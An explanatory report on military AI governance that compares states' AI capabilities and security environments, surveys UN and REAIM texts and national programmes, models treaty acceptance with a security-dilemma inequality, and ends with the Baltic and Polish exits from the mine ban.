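# Military AI governance when states differ in capability and security environment

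## What does it mean that states differ in military AI stage and security environment?

Military AI is the use of artificial intelligence by armed forces for any purpose, from office work to weapons. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 and military AI more broadly since 2023. In 2024, diplomatic texts began to include a short clause recognizing that states are at different stages of military AI and face different security environments. Some armed forces use AI every day, while others hardly use it. Some states have a hostile army across the border, while others have not fought a war for generations. These differences are undisputed, but governments disagree about what follows from them, particularly whether the rules themselves should differ from state to state or only the negotiations should accommodate every kind of state.

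### What military AI covers

States have never agreed on one definition of AI. The UN disarmament office (UNODA) web page *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* loosely defines it as systems that learn, solve problems, make predictions and take decisions at roughly a human level. This definition is broad enough to cover very different systems.

In logistics, an air force can use software to estimate from engine sensor readings when a part will fail, so that mechanics replace it in time. In their submissions to the UN Secretary-General's report *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (A/80/78, 2025), states counted such predictive maintenance among the uses with no direct link to combat.

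Decision-support systems, which are closer to the fighting, analyse data and recommend targets or actions to a human commander. Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that US forces used one, the Maven Smart System, to help identify targets in Iran during the US-Israeli air strikes of February to April 2026. Klare lists Maven under automatic targeting, which can mislead because the software only advises as long as people decide on each strike.

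An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Israel's Harpy drone, in service since the 1990s, is an example. It circles over an area, searches for signals from air-defence radars and dives into a radar when it detects one. The operator picks the area and the time but not the particular radar.

A state's stage of integration, meaning how far its armed forces have adopted AI, has no single value because adoption can vary between uses. An army may manage all its spare parts with AI and own no weapon like the Harpy. The stage of integration also includes skills that an inventory doesn't show, such as testing systems, training people to operate them and overseeing their use. A government that buys finished drones abroad can field AI weapons quickly and still be unable to check the maker's claims about them. States raised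 a version of this worry with the UN Secretary-General, whose list of technological risks includes excessive reliance on outside suppliers.

### The main forums

Four forums matter most for what follows.

- The UN General Assembly, where every member state has a vote, first took up military AI in 2024, and on 30 October 2026 its disarmament committee adopted a third yearly resolution with 171 states in favour, as Nguyen (2026), in *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*, reports.
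- The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a treaty whose parties meet in Geneva, decide by consensus and have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014; in November 2026 they agreed to start drafting an instrument, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026).
- REAIM, short for Responsible AI in the Military Domain, is a series of summits (The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024, A Coruña in 2026) where governments meet companies, academics and civil society and issue texts that bind nobody.
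- The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, is a list of voluntary commitments that other governments can endorse.

### From the format of talks to the content of rules

The clause comes from paragraph 14 of the Blueprint for Action, which REAIM (2024) issued in Seoul. The signatories noted that countries and regions are "at varying stages of integrating AI capabilities" into their armed forces, "come from different security environments" and "have varying security concerns". The Blueprint has 63 signatories, according to HCSS, a Dutch research institute.

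Grammatically, the clause about differences between states applies to the discussion on governance. Under paragraph 13, that discussion should build a common understanding of what the technology can and cannot do. Paragraph 14 calls for "such a discussion" to be open and inclusive, "bearing in mind" the differences, so they are a reason to invite every state and hear its views. Paragraph 15 also calls for capacity-building, meaning training, money, technology or advice, so that developing countries can take a full part.

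Paragraph 14 does not lower any state's duties. The Blueprint's principles make no exception for states that are under threat or at an early stage of military AI. One such principle is that humans remain responsible for the effects of military AI and can never transfer that responsibility to a machine. Phrases such as "as appropriate" give all states some leeway, regardless of their stage or the threats they face. Paragraph 18 comes closest to addressing the content of future rules. It calls for a "flexible, balanced, and realistic approach", citing the speed of technical change.

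An earlier version of this idea appears in REAIM's 2023 Call to Action, which recognised that the implementation of military AI "differs per state" and called for international exchange so that all states, especially developing countries, could benefit. The Call did not mention security environments. It warned that adopting AI late may put a state at a military disadvantage, while adopting it hastily may cause accidental harm, but it presented this as a dilemma for all states and did not suggest that it affects some more than others.

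The clause still had the same meaning when Peru, which had endorsed the Blueprint, used it at the UN. In its 2025 reply to the General Assembly's request for member states' views on military AI, Peru repeated the points about stages and security environments but left out the "security concerns". It made these points under the heading "Format of discussions" and concluded that developing countries needed capacity-building and a bigger part in the talks.

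In the summary at the front of the Secretary-General's report, paragraph 48 contains the suggestion that "any governance approach should take into account" the different stages that states have reached and their "varying security environments". A governance approach includes both how meetings are held and what they produce, whether principles, limits, deadlines or a treaty. The wording therefore turns a reason to listen to every state into a test for the rules, and a government can now argue that rules identical for everyone fail that test.

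Paragraph 48 has very little formal weight. It belongs to the summary sections, which condense what states submitted without prejudice to their individual positions. Elsewhere in those sections, UN officials wrote "several States" or "many States" to show how much support an idea had. Here they wrote "It was suggested", without saying who suggested it. The stronger version may come from another government, or from the officials who summarized submissions from 31 states. The UN Secretary-General did not adopt it in his own conclusions, where he encouraged capacity-building so that all states could take part. Still, the sentence is now in a UN document, and governments cite the differences it mentions in support of aims as far apart as technical help and delay.

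The UN General Assembly has used narrower language. Resolution 79/239, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2024), came three months after the Blueprint. South Korea and the Netherlands, which hosted the first two REAIM summits, led the resolution, so its drafters must have known the Blueprint's clause, but they did not use it. The resolution refers to digital and AI "divides" and to the "needs, priorities and conditions of developing countries", and the remedy is voluntary assistance and shared experience. Resolution 80/58 of December 2025 has the same wording on divides and developing countries and also does not mention security environments.

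The difference in wording matters. With enough training and money, a country that is behind in military AI may close the divide, but help with testing software does not make a hostile neighbour less hostile. The two resolutions therefore deal with the part of the Blueprint's clause about states' different stages of military AI, but not the part about their security environments.

Resolution 80/58 did put the Blueprint's original idea into practice in another way. According to UNODA, the Assembly used the resolution to convene a three-day exchange in Geneva in June 2026, open to all member and observer states, academia, industry and civil society. The United States did not attend, according to Klare.

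By then the summits' texts had also dropped the clause. REAIM's Pathways to Action of February 2026 mentions "levels of technological development" and "existing asymmetries", but only in a paragraph on capacity-building. Ermert (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reports that 35 of 80 states signed it. Security appears in the document chiefly as a reservation each state can apply for itself. Governments, for example, are to share information about their policies and legal reviews "where consistent with national security".

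### Stage and threat are separate

The Blueprint's clause combines two factors that affect compliance with a rule in different ways. A state's stage of integration mostly affects whether it is able to comply. Armed forces with engineers and a test range can routinely meet a duty to test every system thoroughly, but others may be unable to. The security environment, meaning the threats a state faces and the allies it can rely on, affects whether it is willing to comply, since a limit on its own weapons may help an enemy that ignores the limit. A state can be well or badly placed on each factor, which gives four combinations. The placements below are rough.

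South Korea is advanced in military AI and under threat. Its defence ministry set up a data policy division in 2022, a top-level committee on data and AI in 2024 and an AI policy team in 2025. The country borders nuclear-armed North Korea, with which it has an armistice but no peace treaty. A state like this could meet most of the technical requirements of a military AI rule, but its government would hesitate because the rule might weaken its defence in a war.

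It is harder to find a state that is both advanced and safe. The United States comes close in one respect, because no neighbour could invade it, yet its government prepares for conflict with China and Russia. Security environments are hard to classify because each government judges for itself how threatened it is, even though outsiders can observe much of the environment, such as borders, arsenals and alliances. This may be why the Blueprint lists "security concerns" separately. If rules had to allow for concerns as well as environments, almost any state could claim an allowance.

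Costa Rica is behind in military AI and has a safe security environment. It is an extreme case because it has had no army since 1948, so limits on military AI would take nothing away from its defence. Small countries in this position are more likely to lack the specialists they need to follow a technical negotiation. The Blueprint's passage on full participation is meant to address this problem.

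Burkina Faso is behind in military AI and under threat. Jihadist groups have fought its army for about a decade. Robin Geiss, the head of the UN's disarmament research institute, warned that armed groups already use AI for planning, operations and supply (ABC News, *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI*, 2026). A government in this position may need help to meet a rule and also have reasons to fear the rule that such help would not address.

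The two differences also influence each other. War pushes armed forces to adopt new technology quickly, as it has in Ukraine since 2022. One state's progress also affects its neighbours' security environment, so a country can become less safe simply because a rival has built or bought new technology. In their submissions to the UN Secretary-General, states listed concerns including deepening technological asymmetries and the instability that growing imbalances could bring.

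### Single, differentiated and graduated rules

There are several ways to write rules that reflect these differences. Many states already have a duty to conduct weapons reviews, which check whether a new weapon or method of warfare is lawful before it is used. Suppose a treaty went further and required states to publish a summary of each review of an AI-enabled weapon.

A single governance approach would require every party to publish the summaries from the same date and in the same form. Differentiated obligations would vary between states or groups of states within one agreement. For instance, exporters of such weapons might have to publish the summaries, while other parties would only have to keep them on file. Graduated obligations are differentiated obligations that increase in steps with a state's capability, its uses of AI or the time since it joined. A new party might name a responsible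 official in its first year, carry out reviews from its third and publish summaries from its sixth.

A single approach need not treat all weapons alike. In the Pathways, REAIM calls for testing against requirements "proportionate to intended benefits and risks", so a system that recommends targets would need more testing than one that orders spare parts. Every state would apply the same scale, and states with riskier systems would have more work to do. In practice this can look much like graduating obligations by use, but graduated obligations classify the states themselves rather than their systems.

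Paragraph 48 does not specify which of these designs to choose. Negotiators could take the differences into account and still write one rule for all states, at a level that the least equipped can reach and the most threatened can accept. They could also give some states more time or lighter duties. A government that wants no new rule can quote the same sentence, because it sets no limit on how much the differences should count.

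## How far apart are states in military AI?

A rule that makes allowance for a state's stage of integration needs a way to determine that stage. This is easy at the extremes. In early 2026 US forces struck 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days with the help of AI software, while most of the states that UN researchers consulted in 2025 expected to buy their military AI from abroad. Between the extremes, it is often hard to say which of two states is ahead, because no single value describes a state's stage.

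### What a stage consists of

Six components matter for governance.

- Data and computing power are the raw materials. An army needs recordings from its own sensors to train a system for its own conditions, and secure computers to train and run it on.
- Access to models means that the armed forces can use capable AI models, whether they built, licensed or downloaded them.
- Fielded systems are the products that units actually operate, such as drones, targeting software or maintenance tools.
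- Trained staff include operators who know when to distrust an output and engineers who can find out why a system failed.
- Testing and weapons review establish whether a system works as its maker claims and whether its use would be lawful.
- Doctrine and oversight settle when units may use a system, who answers for the result and who can stop it.

A government can buy drones or a software licence within months, but it needs years to build test ranges and develop a staff of engineers and experienced legal reviewers. *An Evidence-Based Road Map for Future Policy Action* (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, 2025), written for the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), recommends that every state set standards for its data, manage each system from design to retirement, train its personnel and update its doctrine. A supplier can help with this work but can't do it for the state.

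A state's legal duties don't depend on its military AI capability. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, requires its parties to review new weapons. China, Russia and Ukraine are parties, but the United States, Israel and India are not. The United States still reviews its weapons under its own policy, and a party to the treaty may review theirs poorly or not at all.

A single score hides these differences. Suppose an index rates each state from one to five on fielded systems and on oversight. A country with thousands of AI drones and nobody to test them gets five and one. Another with careful reviewers and hardly any drones gets one and five. Both average three, but a duty to test would be hard for the first to meet and easy for the second. A limit on drones would greatly restrict the first and have almost no effect on the second. One state is clearly ahead of another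 only if it leads in every component.

A state can also score low by choice. *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (Afina, 2026) summarizes five regional consultations that UNIDIR facilitated in 2025. Participants from Latin America and the Caribbean pointed out that their region has no wars between states and that their armed forces spend much of their effort on tasks such as disaster relief and building airports. Several states objected to describing greater lethality as an opportunity. A state with this outlook may never want AI weapons, so calling it late in adopting them would be misleading.

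### The United States

Evidence on US military AI is unusually detailed because officials discuss the technology in public. Project Maven began as an effort to recognize people and vehicles in drone video. According to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, the project reached Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017. Today's Maven Smart System, made by the company Palantir, combines feeds from drones, satellites and other sources on one screen, which staff use to find and choose targets.

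The Maven Smart System had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, according to Harper (2026), *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, which reports from a conference with Pentagon officials. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, said there that the count was 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* reports that US Central Command counted 1,000 targets on the first day alone. Central Command's commander said that AI tools could cut processes that take hours or days to seconds, but DefenseScoop notes that he did not name the tools.

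All these figures come from the department that runs Maven. They cover volume and speed, but not how many of the targets the software found, how often staff rejected its suggestions or how many strikes hit the wrong people.

The same officials said that the Pentagon is short of secure computing power, because it can't use commercial data centres to train a model on classified data. Stanley said that the department was "really good" at tactical uses but not at connecting its supply and logistics data, which it would need in a war lasting months. The most active known user of AI targeting is therefore, by its own account, much weaker at using AI for logistics.

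The US government is also reorganizing its forces around the technology. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would become the 12th US combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). Two months later, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for the command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

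Oversight exists, but outsiders know little about how well it works. A Pentagon directive revised in 2023 requires senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The directive's definitions determine which weapons need approval, and Tan (2026) warns in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. A Senate panel has also approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

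Decision-support software such as Maven raises a different problem, because its part in a person's decision can remain hidden. Shabibi reports that during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that US staff had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor, who lost an arm, said that he and the two friends who died were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Shabibi also finds that civilian harm in Somalia rose after Maven was introduced there. The military keeps secret which strikes relied on the software, so outsiders cannot establish whether it contributed. The finding still counts against the promise that AI targeting would reduce harm.

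### China, Russia and Ukraine

There is plenty of evidence that China is developing military AI, but very little about how well it performs. *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), a student report for UNIDIR, lists several projects. Military engineers are training AI to coordinate swarms of drones and four-legged "robot wolves". The state-owned arms maker Norinco unveiled an autonomous combat vehicle in early 2025 that runs on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Researchers with military funding claimed perfect accuracy for an AI system that designs the electrical layout of warships.

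Reports of China's military AI systems are mostly developers' announcements, and China has not fought a major war since 1979 where it could have tested such systems. Grantland and colleagues cite a 2020 Brookings Institution report for the view that nobody can judge the maturity of China's systems with high confidence, but the report's age makes it weak evidence about the present. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, includes China among the militaries where AI has become integral to modernizing targeting.

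US export controls have kept advanced chips from Chinese defence firms, although Grantland and colleagues expect domestic production to ease the shortage. China's best-known commitment on human oversight covers only nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Xi and Biden agreed that humans should control the decision to use them. Grantland and colleagues mistakenly describe this as an agreement on autonomous weapons, which would be a much bigger concession.

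Russia and Ukraine are in almost the opposite position, with a great deal of combat experience and improvised technology. According to Grantland and colleagues, both sides rely on cheap commercial drones and open-source software. Russian developers have produced small programs for single tasks, such as Glaz, which extracts map coordinates from drone video, and Groza, which calculates firing data for artillery. By 2025 Russia was collecting video, strike results and records of individual operators' performance on a large scale to improve its tactics. Russian officials still say Russia is one and a half to two years behind Ukraine.

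An often-quoted estimate links 70–80% of casualties in this war to drones. It is weak evidence of how much AI is used, because people steer many of these drones by remote control. A program like Glaz is also hard to place in the usual categories, since it does one simple calculation yet shortens the process from seeing a target to firing at it.

Much less is public about how either army tests such tools or reviews their legality. Records of strike results show which software helps to hit targets, and engineers can improve it within weeks, but the records don't show whether the targets were lawful. The war has therefore led both states to advance quickly on the first three components, but there is no comparable public evidence of progress on the others.

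### Israel and India

Israel has a strong domestic industry and has long fielded systems such as the Harpy. According to RUSI, it has also used AI for targeting in Gaza. Chatham House (2026), a London research institute, describes Israel's national AI strategy as highly securitized, with investment in military robotics and autonomous warfare. Some of what is known about Israel's oversight comes from its diplomacy. In the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons in 2025, most states supported the term "context-appropriate human control and judgment". Israel and India had reservations and asked, for example, whether the term would require such control during design as well as use, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026). Israel's position in the talks doesn't show what its own commanders have to do before an attack.

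India's standing in AI depends on how it is measured. CNAS (2026), a Washington research institute, lists India with South Korea, the United Kingdom and Taiwan among a handful of jurisdictions with operational national programmes in computing, models and data, which puts it close to the top by that measure. But *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) reports that 90% of India's AI computing runs on American servers and that all of the more than 38,000 graphics processors in its national AI programme are foreign. Both accounts can be right, because a country can have programmes in all three areas without controlling any of them.

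India has also used military AI in combat. Gupta cites AI-assisted targeting in its conflict with Pakistan in May 2025. India's defence ministry launched a framework for evaluating the trustworthiness of military AI in October 2024, but the framework's existence doesn't show how many systems have been evaluated under it. South Korea also depends on foreign suppliers. Gupta notes that it has committed $75 billion to national AI, and that its home-grown models run on chips from the US company Nvidia.

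### States that mainly buy

Most states will never build advanced military AI. In the consultations that Afina summarizes, most participating states saw themselves as buyers of foreign technology. They complained of too little money, weak digital infrastructure and a shortage of people able to buy such systems responsibly. These accounts are self-reported and unaudited, but states have little reason to exaggerate such weaknesses to their neighbours. Some have set up oversight before acquiring much military AI. One state has created a unit in its armed forces to ensure that military AI complies with IHL.

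A buyer's difficulties start with testing. Suppose an army in the Sahel buys drones that recognize vehicles, using software the maker trained on images of tanks in European fields. To find out how often the software mistakes a farmer's pickup for a military vehicle, the army needs thousands of labelled images from its own region, engineers to run the trials and permission to see the system's records. To correct the errors, it would also need computers to retrain the model and access to its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The contract may provide none of these. Even a careful test goes out of date when the supplier updates the software. In their submissions to the UN Secretary-General, states listed poor testing procedures among the risks of military AI.

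Irma Argüello, the head of an Argentine security foundation, addressed this position at the UN exchange in Geneva in June 2026. In the resulting brief, *Capacity-Building as Risk-Reduction Infrastructure for Military AI* (Argüello, 2026), she warns that a state may believe it is buying a capability when "it is importing dependency". She proposes five questions for a government to answer before it signs a contract, and recent cases show why most of them matter.

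States differ in who controls updates and remote access to their military AI. In 2022 Ukrainian sea drones lost their connection on the way to Russian ships in Crimea because Elon Musk, whose company runs the Starlink satellite network, had decided not to activate it there. Gupta, who recounts the case, also warns of a "soft kill switch" that would let a supplier slow a system down or quietly make it less accurate. A buyer that doesn't run its own tests might not notice, though Gupta cites no instance of this happening in a war.

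Argüello then asks which laws bind the supplier. She worries that a foreign government could interrupt a service through sanctions, export controls or a direct order. According to Gupta, the imaging company Planet Labs withheld satellite pictures of Iran and the surrounding war zone in 2026 at the White House's request. Chinese suppliers are no safer, because Chinese law requires companies to cooperate with the state's security services.

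The third question is whether the buyer can audit, test and explain the system. France sold India Rafale fighter jets but kept the source code for the radar, mission computer and electronic warfare equipment. As a result, India needs French permission to make major changes or fit its own weapons. AI makes this problem worse, since a buyer couldn't tell from the source code alone why a trained model chose a particular target.

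The fourth question is who investigates incidents and who can suspend the system. If a purchased system strikes a school, investigators need its logs, which the supplier may hold. The contract should therefore settle both points in advance.

Finally, Argüello asks whether the state could leave the supplier without losing the capability, and this is where large and small buyers differ most. The Pentagon designated the AI company Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026, after the company tried to restrict use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Gupta reports that OpenAI stepped in within hours. A small state in a dispute with its only supplier would have no such replacement and little prospect of winning in the courts of the supplier's home country.

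Argüello acknowledges that even the most developed states depend on private companies for parts of their AI, but states differ in their ability to bargain with these companies, inspect their products and replace them. She lists nine capacities that a state needs, none of which involves owning an advanced weapon. They include legal knowledge, supplier assessment, auditing, incident response and the safe retirement of systems. She concludes that states should acquire the capacity to govern AI systems before they get access to sensitive ones. This is sound advice for a country with time to prepare, but a government under attack is likely to buy systems before it has built that capacity.

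### What the available counts measure

Several organizations have tried to compare countries, and their results depend heavily on what they count. The anonymous *Global Military AI Tracker* (2026) covered 73 countries in June 2026 and listed 54 of them (74%) as having a military AI strategy or policy. Its generous definition includes general national AI strategies with security implications, so a country can qualify without any rules for its armed forces.

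The tracker also records military AI activity in all 73 countries, but this is partly because of how they were chosen. It covers the biggest military spenders, the largest armies, the middle powers and any other country with documented activity, but excludes the United States and China. The 74% figure therefore can't represent all states. "Activity" is also a loose category, since it includes companies whose models are only "credibly positioned" for military use.

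Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, offers a map that compares 45 countries' policies on procurement, ethics, safety and security, cooperation between allies, and adoption. The map can show where a state's policies are strong or weak, but not whether soldiers follow them. MacKenzie reports in *ARI releases new map tool to track global AI defense policies* that policy activity has risen sharply but unevenly, and that countries in the Global South trail in policies on adoption. The United States leads in use but lags in ethical frameworks. Much of the existing policy is guidance or political signalling and sets no binding requirements for buying or deploying a system.

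*Who Can Change Course?* (2026) suggests a sounder method, although it deals with civilian AI. It takes five components from an index by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and compares each country with the median of 38 countries on each component separately, which gives a profile instead of a rank. But the index leaves out China, and its figures describe 2024, before many recent uses of generative AI. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) proposes measuring national power by computing capacity and the number of leading models a country has produced. That might help to sort the few producers, but it can't distinguish between the many states that have produced none.

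None of these counts measures how well an army tests its systems, which would matter most for a rule about testing. Researchers count published strategies because governments keep test results secret. A country can therefore rise in such an index by publishing a strategy, but not by testing its systems thoroughly in secret.

### How quickly a stage can change

Even an accurate classification of states could be out of date within a year, partly because militaries can use commercial models without training their own. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform that offers its 3 million staff models from several US companies, according to Chatham House. A smaller force could license similar models for office work or intelligence analysis, but could lose them just as quickly if the supplier or its government ended the service.

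Open-weight models offer a second route. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone can download a model, run it on their own computers and adapt it. DeepSeek released its best-known open-weight model in January 2025, and Norinco showed its combat vehicle early that year. A demonstration vehicle is still a long way from a fielded one, but Norinco no longer had to train a large model, which is the most expensive step. Adaptation can also make up for a weaker model. CNAS describes how the Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a Swiss model, to translate confidential documents and got better results than with a Meta model.

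Open-weight models reduce a buyer's dependence on suppliers, because no supplier can switch off a downloaded model and the user can test and retrain it. Chatham House finds that worries about US law are pushing middle powers towards open-source models and domestic computing. France has gone further by relying on a domestic company. It created a defence AI agency in 2024, and by early 2026 its armed forces had an agreement with the French developer Mistral for models and software. Few countries have a comparable developer. The rest still need chips, computers and specialists to make good use of a free model, and the chips mostly come from abroad.

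High defence spending could speed up these changes. Chatham House argues that investment in AI with both civilian and military uses may let smaller and middle powers catch up with the leaders. That forecast applies to only some of the components. A state can download a model and have access to it the same day, but it still has to train legal advisers and teach commanders to recognize bad recommendations. A fast advance therefore tends to widen the gap between what an army can field and what it can oversee. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* warns that states are already deploying these technologies under haphazard policies or none.

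If a treaty sorts states into fixed groups, a country that joined as a beginner could acquire advanced systems two years later and still have a beginner's light duties, just when its testing and oversight were weakest. Negotiators could reclassify states every year or two, or tie duties to the systems a state fields, so that each purchase would bring its own obligations. Either solution would work only if other governments could find out what a state had acquired, which is much harder for software than for tanks.

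## How does a threatened state judge a proposed rule?

A government that can't find out what AI its rival has acquired can't tell whether the rival is keeping a promise to hold back. A safe country can accept that doubt, but one that expects an invasion may refuse to sign an agreement because of it. Political scientists have studied this problem since the early Cold War, and their work explains why a government may want a rule, consider it fair and still reject it.

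### The security dilemma

The political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma in his 1950 article *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*. No higher authority protects states, so each has to provide for its own defence. A government that fears an attack arms itself. Its neighbours can see the weapons but not the intention behind them, so they arm as well, and the first government then has more to fear. Two governments can enter an arms race this way even if both only want to be left alone.

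Robert Jervis, in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), asked when states can escape the spiral. He used Rousseau's story about hunters who surround a stag. If they all stay in position, they eat well, but if one runs after a rabbit, the stag escapes and the others go hungry. Every hunter prefers the stag, yet he may chase a rabbit if he suspects another hunter is about to.

Arms limits can fail in the same way. Suppose two rivals agree that a person must approve every drone strike. In a war, each side jams the other's radio links. The side that kept the agreement loses contact with its drones and can't use them, while a side that secretly retained an autonomous mode goes on attacking. The honest side discovers the cheating too late to catch up. Jervis concluded that states are more likely to cooperate if they gain more from it, lose less when others cheat and have better reasons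 to expect others to keep their word.

He also thought that the type of weapon makes a difference. A fortress can't be used to invade anyone, so a state can build one without alarming its neighbours. It is much harder to tell whether military AI is meant for attack or defence. Software that recognizes tanks in drone video can help an army stop an invasion or launch one, and a satellite photograph doesn't show which its developers had in mind. South Korea might buy faster targeting software only to destroy artillery that is firing on Seoul, but North Korea's leaders could still see it as preparation for a first strike.

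Jervis considered the security dilemma worst when attackers also have the advantage over defenders. The evidence on whether AI favors attackers is mixed. Cheap drones have made it dangerous for either army in Ukraine to advance, which helps the defender. But faster targeting rewards whoever strikes first, as the first day of the US air campaign in Iran suggests.

### The acceptance condition

A short inequality describes the choice from one government's point of view. The government accepts a rule if

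b > p(1 − v)L + c

- b is the gain from mutual restraint, such as fewer accidents or a slower arms race.
- p is the chance that a rival breaks the rule and exploits it.
- L is the loss that the state would then suffer.
- v is the share of that loss, from 0 to 1, that verification and response avert.
- c is the cost of compliance, for example for engineers, test ranges and lawyers.

The right-hand side adds the state's expected loss from cheating to c, the burden it bears even if everyone is honest. If a rival cheats and nobody notices, the state loses L. If the state notices early, it can respond, perhaps by restarting its own programme, and loses only (1 − v)L. The government multiplies this amount by p because cheating is uncertain. All the amounts must be in the same unit, and L must include any part of b that disappears when the rival cheats.

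Verification and response share one term because neither is much use without the other. An inspector's report doesn't protect a state that can't respond to it, and the ability to rearm within a month does little for a state that learns of cheating only after a year.

Rearranging the inequality shows that a state accepts the rule only if p, the risk of cheating, is below (b − c) / ((1 − v)L). When L is much larger than b, as it would be if losing a war were at stake, even a small risk of cheating is enough for the state to refuse.

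### Worked cases

Suppose that b is 10 and L is 100 for every state. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for a real country. The table gives the right-hand side of the inequality, which has to be below 10 for the state to accept the rule.

| State | What others offer | p | v | c | Right-hand side | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and capable | Nothing | 0.05 | 0 | 2 | 7 | Accepts |
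| Threatened and capable | Nothing | 0.3 | 0 | 2 | 32 | Refuses |
| Threatened and capable | Aid covering all its costs | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 30 | Refuses |
| Threatened and capable | Verification and response | 0.3 | 0.8 | 2 | 8 | Accepts |
| Safe with little capacity | Nothing | 0.02 | 0 | 12 | 14 | Refuses |
| Safe with little capacity | Perfect verification and response | 0.02 | 1 | 12 | 12 | Refuses |
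| Safe with little capacity | Aid covering half its costs | 0.02 | 0 | 6 | 8 | Accepts |

The safe, capable state sees a 5% chance that a rival will exploit the rule. Its expected loss from exploitation is 5, and it loses another 2 by complying. The total of 7 is less than its gain of 10, so it would accept the rule without any verification. If the other figures stayed the same, it would refuse once it put the chance of exploitation at 8% or more.

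The threatened state has the same engineers and lawyers but puts this chance at 30%, which makes its expected loss 30. Free training and equipment would hardly affect its decision, because even if other states paid all its costs, the total would only fall from 32 to 30. If verification and response could avert 80% of the loss, the expected loss would drop to 6 and the state would accept. A weak inspection scheme would not be enough, because v, the share of the loss averted, has to exceed about 0.73.

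The rule costs the safe state with little capacity 12, which is more than its whole gain from the rule. Perfect verification would remove its small expected loss of 2, but the state would still have a reason to refuse. Aid that halves its costs would lower the total of cost and expected loss from 14 to 8. In a negotiation, this state may sound as reluctant as the threatened one, but it needs something very different.

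A state can also have both problems. If p is 0.3 and c is 12, the total is 42. The offers that won over the other two reluctant states, verification and response at 0.8 and aid for half the costs, together reduce it to 12. Each offer leaves a remainder of 6, and the sum is still more than the gain, so the state refuses. Negotiators who offer a standard package of some inspection and some training may therefore lose the states that are both poor and under threat.

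Burkina Faso's position is harder still, since its main enemies are jihadist groups rather than another government. Inspectors of states' laboratories would learn nothing about an armed group's drones. Any increase in v would have to come from response, such as help from allies or better defences against drones.

### What the inequality leaves out

In the inequality p is fixed, but in the security dilemma it depends on what other states do. If one of two rivals refuses a rule, the other has more reason to fear an attack, and its p rises. Both can therefore end up refusing a rule that they would otherwise have accepted. Conversely, a state that limits its own forces first may lower its rival's p.

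The inequality also omits a government's own wish to cheat. A state that plans to break a rule in secret has a strong reason to sign it, so a state's signature doesn't prove that the inequality holds for it. A government may also overstate p to avoid a rule it dislikes for other reasons.

Alliances affect several terms at once. An ally that promises to fight reduces L and strengthens the response to cheating. The ally may also press a government to accept a rule, or to keep weapons that the alliance's plans rely on.

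Domestic politics can change the result even if no term changes, because a new government may weigh the same risks differently. A government that considers a weapon morally unacceptable may give it up even if its rivals keep theirs, and may stay in a treaty even when the inequality implies it should leave. Because the inequality omits these factors, it is a poor predictor of any particular vote. It is more useful for separating the reasons behind a refusal, and it can be tested on a treaty that several threatened states have recently left.

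### The mine ban as a test

The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans the use, stockpiling, production and transfer of anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or touches them. Anti-vehicle mines remain legal. About 165 states had joined by 2024, but Russia, China and the United States had not. In 2025, five members that border Russia gave notice that they were leaving.

| State | Joined | Notified the UN | Exit took effect |
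|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | 2003 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Estonia | 2004 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | 2005 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 2012 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 2012 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

Poland, Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania all blamed Russia when they left the Mine Ban Treaty. No humanitarian disarmament treaty had ever lost so many members, according to *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026). In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland and the Baltic states jointly recommended leaving because security on NATO's eastern flank had "fundamentally deteriorated" (ABC News, *Poland and Baltic states recommend leaving antipersonnel land mine treaty*). Lithuania's foreign minister called Putin's Russia the greatest long-term existential threat to Europe and said his country needed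 every available means of defence (The Brussels Times, *Estonia and Lithuania withdraw from landmine treaty*). Finnish officials also cited growing threats (Euromaidan Press, *Ban lifted*).

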